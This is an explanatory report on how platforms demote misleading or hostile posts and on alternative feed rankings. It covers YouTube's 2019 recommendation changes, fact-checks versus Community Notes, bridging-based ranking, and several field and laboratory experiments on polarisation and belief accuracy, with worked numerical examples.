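The simplest kind of demotion multiplies a post's score:

demoted score = ordinary score × (1 − penalty)

The penalty might be a fixed 80% for any post that a fact-checker rates false. It might instead equal a classifier's estimated probability that the post is misleading, much as some of Facebook's 2020 emergency measures did for hate speech and incitement. Li and Gao's threshold gate also multiplies scores, but it depends on expected replies, whereas this kind of demotion requires judging the content.

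When misleading posts are rare, even a good classifier can flag many accurate ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are misleading, and a classifier catches 86 of them but also flags 2% of the accurate posts. Of the 284 posts it flags, 198 (70%) are accurate. If it flagged only 0.2% of the accurate posts, about 19% of the flagged posts would be accurate. A platform therefore has to decide how many accurate posts it is willing to demote for each misleading one.

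### What YouTube's 70% measures

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. It gave flat-earth videos, miracle cures and false claims about 9/11 as examples. YouTube said the change would affect less than 1% of its content, and that the videos could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

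YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published that December, explains who decides what to demote. Outside evaluators rate videos using public guidelines, giving up to nine opinions on each, and doctors assess claims about medical treatments. YouTube trains models on the evaluators' consensus and uses them to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. By early autumn, US watch time of this material from "non-subscribed recommendations" had fallen by an average of 70% since January.

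That figure excludes views from searches, subscriptions and links on other websites. If the recommendations it covers had supplied 40% of the watch time for such videos, a 70% cut would have reduced the total by 28%, assuming nobody found the videos another way. YouTube didn't report any effect on beliefs.

In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked YouTube's claim from outside the company. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and recorded the next 20 videos that YouTube recommended to a visitor with no viewing history. They then used a classifier trained on about 1,100 labelled videos to estimate how likely each of the day's 1,000 most recommended videos was to promote a conspiracy theory.

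The conspiratorial share of recommendations peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% in June 2019, which is broadly consistent with YouTube's figures. Recommendations beside popular videos reach more people, so Faddoul and colleagues also weighted each recommendation by the views of the video it appeared beside. By this measure, the share rose steadily after May 2019 and ended only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

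The 40% figure is compatible with the 70% figure because YouTube measured what its users watched, while Faddoul and colleagues measured what YouTube recommended to an anonymous visitor. Both comparisons start just after a surge in conspiracy videos, so some of the decline might have happened without a policy change.

The three subjects that YouTube had named were rare among the recommended conspiracy videos, while other conspiracy theories still appeared regularly. This suggests that demotion works best on subjects that get close scrutiny. The 9/11 results in Tomlein and colleagues' audit suggest that even on those subjects, demotion may not protect people with a history of watching such videos.

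Demotion on YouTube may also have affected other platforms. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, tracked links to YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit over the eight months around the announcement. Sharing declined on both platforms for the conspiracy videos that Faddoul's team had identified and for videos from a network of politically extreme channels. However, sharing of other videos from conspiracy-oriented channels rose on Reddit, possibly because these channels switched to milder material that YouTube was less likely to demote.

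Buntain and colleagues compared time periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other events may have contributed to these trends. YouTube also doesn't disclose which videos it demotes, so they inferred them from other researchers' audits.

### Fact-checks and Community Notes

Facebook based many of its demotions on outside fact-checkers' ratings. It also applied those ratings to matching posts and counted them against repeat offenders. Facebook said in 2018 that rating a story false cut its future views by more than 80% on average. Bagchi and colleagues' estimate for the emergency measures doesn't test this claim, because it covers many changes at once.

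In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, modelled on X's system. Users, rather than fact-checkers, now decide which posts need a correction, and they write and rate the corrections themselves. A fact-check also reduced a post's distribution, but Meta has said that a note does not.

A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to control the system, but many posts never get a public note. In Chrysidis and colleagues' collection, only about three in ten posts did.

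Notes also take time to write and rate, and the post keeps spreading in the meantime. Suppose half of a post's remaining views arrive every six hours, and a note halves the views that come after it, because readers stop sharing the post. With these made-up figures, the effect on total views would be:

| Note appears after | Views still to come | Reduction in total views |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 79% | 40% |
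| 6 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 12 hours | 25% | 13% |
| 24 hours | 6% | 3% |

Total views of misleading posts would fall by less than 4% if three in ten got a note after 12 hours and the rest got none. Notes would reduce views more if posts spread more slowly. They may also correct the beliefs of people who read them, which view counts wouldn't measure.

Fact-checks have the same timing problem. In this example, an 80% cut that began after 24 hours would reduce total views by only 5%. But Facebook's penalties for copies and repeat offenders could take effect before a new post had spread. Community Notes without a ranking penalty don't replace that protection.

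Researchers could estimate the effect of Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the United States by tracking exposure to the same false claims there and in countries where fact-checking continued for longer.

### Ranking by approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. The Harvard Ash Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking* presents it as a response to how platforms now reward divisive behaviour with attention.

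Suppose 60% of left-leaning users and 60% of right-leaning users like one post. A second post appeals to 95% of left-leaning users and 10% of right-leaning users. A simple bridging rule scores each post by its approval in the group that likes it less:

| Ranking rule | First post | Second post | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval among left-leaning users | 60% | 95% | Second |
| Approval among right-leaning users | 60% | 10% | First |
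| Overall approval, equal groups | 60% | 52.5% | First |
| Overall approval, 70% of users lean left | 60% | 69.5% | Second |
| Bridging: the lower of the two groups | 60% | 10% | First |

A feed personalised by political leaning would show the second post prominently to left-leaning users. Ranking by overall approval would place the first post higher if the groups were equal in size, but not if most users leaned left. The bridging rule ranks the posts the same way whatever the size of the groups.

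None of these rules checks whether a post is true. If the first post were a health rumour that appealed to both sides and the second an accurate report that embarrassed one party, bridging would promote the rumour. Community Notes reduces this risk by asking people whether a correction is helpful rather than whether they like a post.

### Five alternative rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested bridging and other alternatives on real feeds. Their 9,386 American participants installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers assigned each person at random to the platforms' ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives:

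| Ranker | Change to the feed | How it judged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Google's text classifiers |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | Google's text classifiers |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | A language model |
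| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties | A language model |
| Add News | Added news on topics that matched the user's interests | Experts' ratings of news outlets |

Combined, the five rankers reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The last survey took place in January, so these results reflect 3 to 4.5 months of altered feeds.

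The result was statistically significant but not strongly so, and it was one of ten main outcomes. Hostility fell by 0.042 standard deviations with the ranker that demoted toxic posts and by 0.044 with Add News. The other three rankers had no significant effect individually, although their estimates were in the same direction. The data can't establish which ranker works best.

None of the rankers significantly changed how much people knew about the news. This is most surprising for Add News, which drew on 95 credible outlets and filled up to 15% of the feed with news. People may have scrolled past the added stories or already known about them. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feed.

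The effects on engagement were mixed. Participants spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, particularly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Unpleasant news might explain the result for Add News. Both rankers also added posts from accounts that participants hadn't chosen to follow.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone, because the change would also reach phones and give creators a reason to post differently. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The team didn't report exposure to misleading content. The extension saved 196 million items from participants' feeds, but the team had not yet analysed their text when it announced the results in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to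 Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Analysing those items could show whether less hostile feeds also contained fewer falsehoods.

### Demoting hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a similar browser extension to demote hostile political posts on X. *Science* published their study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025. The researchers chose eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and biased treatment of politicised facts, and counted a post as hostile or antidemocratic if it had at least four. A language model applied this standard to each political post but didn't check whether the posts were true.

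The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feeds unchanged for the first three. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw at the start. In one test, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, cutting exposure by 91% compared with a control group. In a separate test, it added more of them, raising exposure by 23%. Afterwards, people who saw fewer felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder.

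For someone who viewed the average 158 posts a day, these changes amount to about 15 fewer or 4 more hostile posts a day. Adding a few seems to have had as much effect as removing many, but both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points.

Stray and colleagues call their 1.5-point result similar to this one, but they measured the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, while Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings towards the other party. Part of the 1.5-point effect came from people becoming cooler towards their own party, so their feelings towards the other party must have warmed by less than 1.5 points.

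Accounts of the effect on engagement also differ. The November 2024 draft of the study reported no significant change in time on X or in rates of likes and reposts, but noted that a larger study might find small differences. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. Platforms that adopt this kind of demotion may therefore see some reduction in engagement.

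A ranking can also demote the accounts that dominate a feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build feeds. The researchers compared a chronological feed, an engagement-ranked feed and a feed that demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts while promoting constructive ones. Moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement-ranked feed than in the chronological one before the 2024 election, and nearly 80% more common afterwards.

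The third feed consistently showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-ranked one. Its users also judged more accurately how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, and they enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. However, the gain in accuracy concerned beliefs about other users, and the reported results don't cover false claims. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results might not carry over to other platforms.

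### Accuracy in a laboratory feed

In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) tested whether rankings made people's beliefs more accurate. A 2026 version with the same title reports the same main findings. In the first stage, about 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts that argued for or against six claims. In the second, about 1,000 others stated their beliefs before and after seeing three posts on each claim.

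Three of the claims were forecasts about the stock market, President Biden's approval rating and whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers scored the accuracy of each belief by its squared error. July 2023 did set the record, so someone who raised their estimate from 60% to 70% reduced their squared error from 40² = 1,600 to 30² = 900.

The researchers compared five ways of choosing the three posts:

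- Random ranking picked them by chance.
- Engagement ranking used the posts with the most votes of any kind, up or down.
- Personalised engagement ranking used those with the most upvotes from the participant's own political side.
- Bridging used those with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
- "Intelligence-based" ranking looked for arguments that the other side liked and the participant's own side had neither upvoted nor downvoted.

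Personalised engagement ranking did worst on average, both for accuracy and for agreement on the three claims that had no factual answer. Yet participants rated its posts the most insightful and gave them the most upvotes.

The alternatives were less successful than this contrast suggests. Intelligence-based ranking produced more accurate individual forecasts than personalised engagement ranking in 72% of comparisons between groups of participants. But ordinary engagement ranking did better than intelligence-based ranking in 75% of comparisons, even though participants found the posts it selected the least civil and the most emotional. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* says that the intelligence-based method improved accuracy compared with "engagement-based ranking", but this is true only of the personalised version.

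Bridging increased agreement more than personalised engagement ranking did, but less than random ranking. One reason may be that the researchers defined bridging as an even balance of likes between the two sides, so a post that 5% of each side liked would rank above one that 60% of one side and 55% of the other liked. Ranking posts by the lower of the two sides' approval rates would put the more popular post first.

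These percentages are also less certain than they sound. Each ranking had only about 200 participants, from whom the researchers drew 10,000 overlapping groups of 100. Any two groups shared about half their members, so the comparisons don't show how much the results would vary with different participants. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* also reports that the effects varied greatly by topic. There were only three forecasts, so a feed could do well because its posts happened to push people towards the eventual outcome.

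The experiment shows that the choice of posts can change beliefs within minutes, but not how long the changes last or what happens when people see the same false claim repeatedly over months.

### User controls and automatic correction

Platforms can also let users adjust their own feeds. YouTube lets people delete their viewing history, remove unwanted recommendations and choose topics. Bluesky goes further by letting users subscribe to any of thousands of feeds built by other people, as *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) explains. Members of Stray and colleagues' team are building tools to make feeds like the team's available on Bluesky.

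Such controls let users decide what to avoid, so people who want misleading content have little reason to filter it out. Suppose a tenth of users see 80% of the misleading content on a platform and don't change their settings. If everyone else halved their exposure, the total would fall by only 10%.

Engineers have also proposed systems that monitor users' responses and automatically adjust the feed to limit harm. Pagan, Philippou and De Pasquale (2025), in *Learning to Control Misinformation*, simulated one. Their recommender tries to match its users' emotional intensity, measured from 0 to 1, but pays a penalty for recommending emotional content. In the simplest version, the intensity it aims for at each step is:

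target intensity = users' average intensity ÷ (1 + penalty strength)

If the average is 0.7 and the penalty strength is 2.5, the target is 0.2. The recommender then observes its users again and recalculates. In a simulation with 100 users and 4,000 real-world statements, half of them false, this reduced the share of recommendations that were false by up to 76%. However, the closer the recommender kept to calm statements, the less well its recommendations matched users' emotional state.

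The method works in the simulation because the false statements were more emotional on average, scoring 0.54 against 0.38 for the true ones. Pagan and colleagues also meant to penalise new content more heavily than old, but they set the penalty's decay rate to zero, so the simulation didn't test this part. Nobody in the system checks whether statements are true, so a calm but false assurance that a medicine is safe could pass the filter, while a frightening but accurate warning about it would lose reach.
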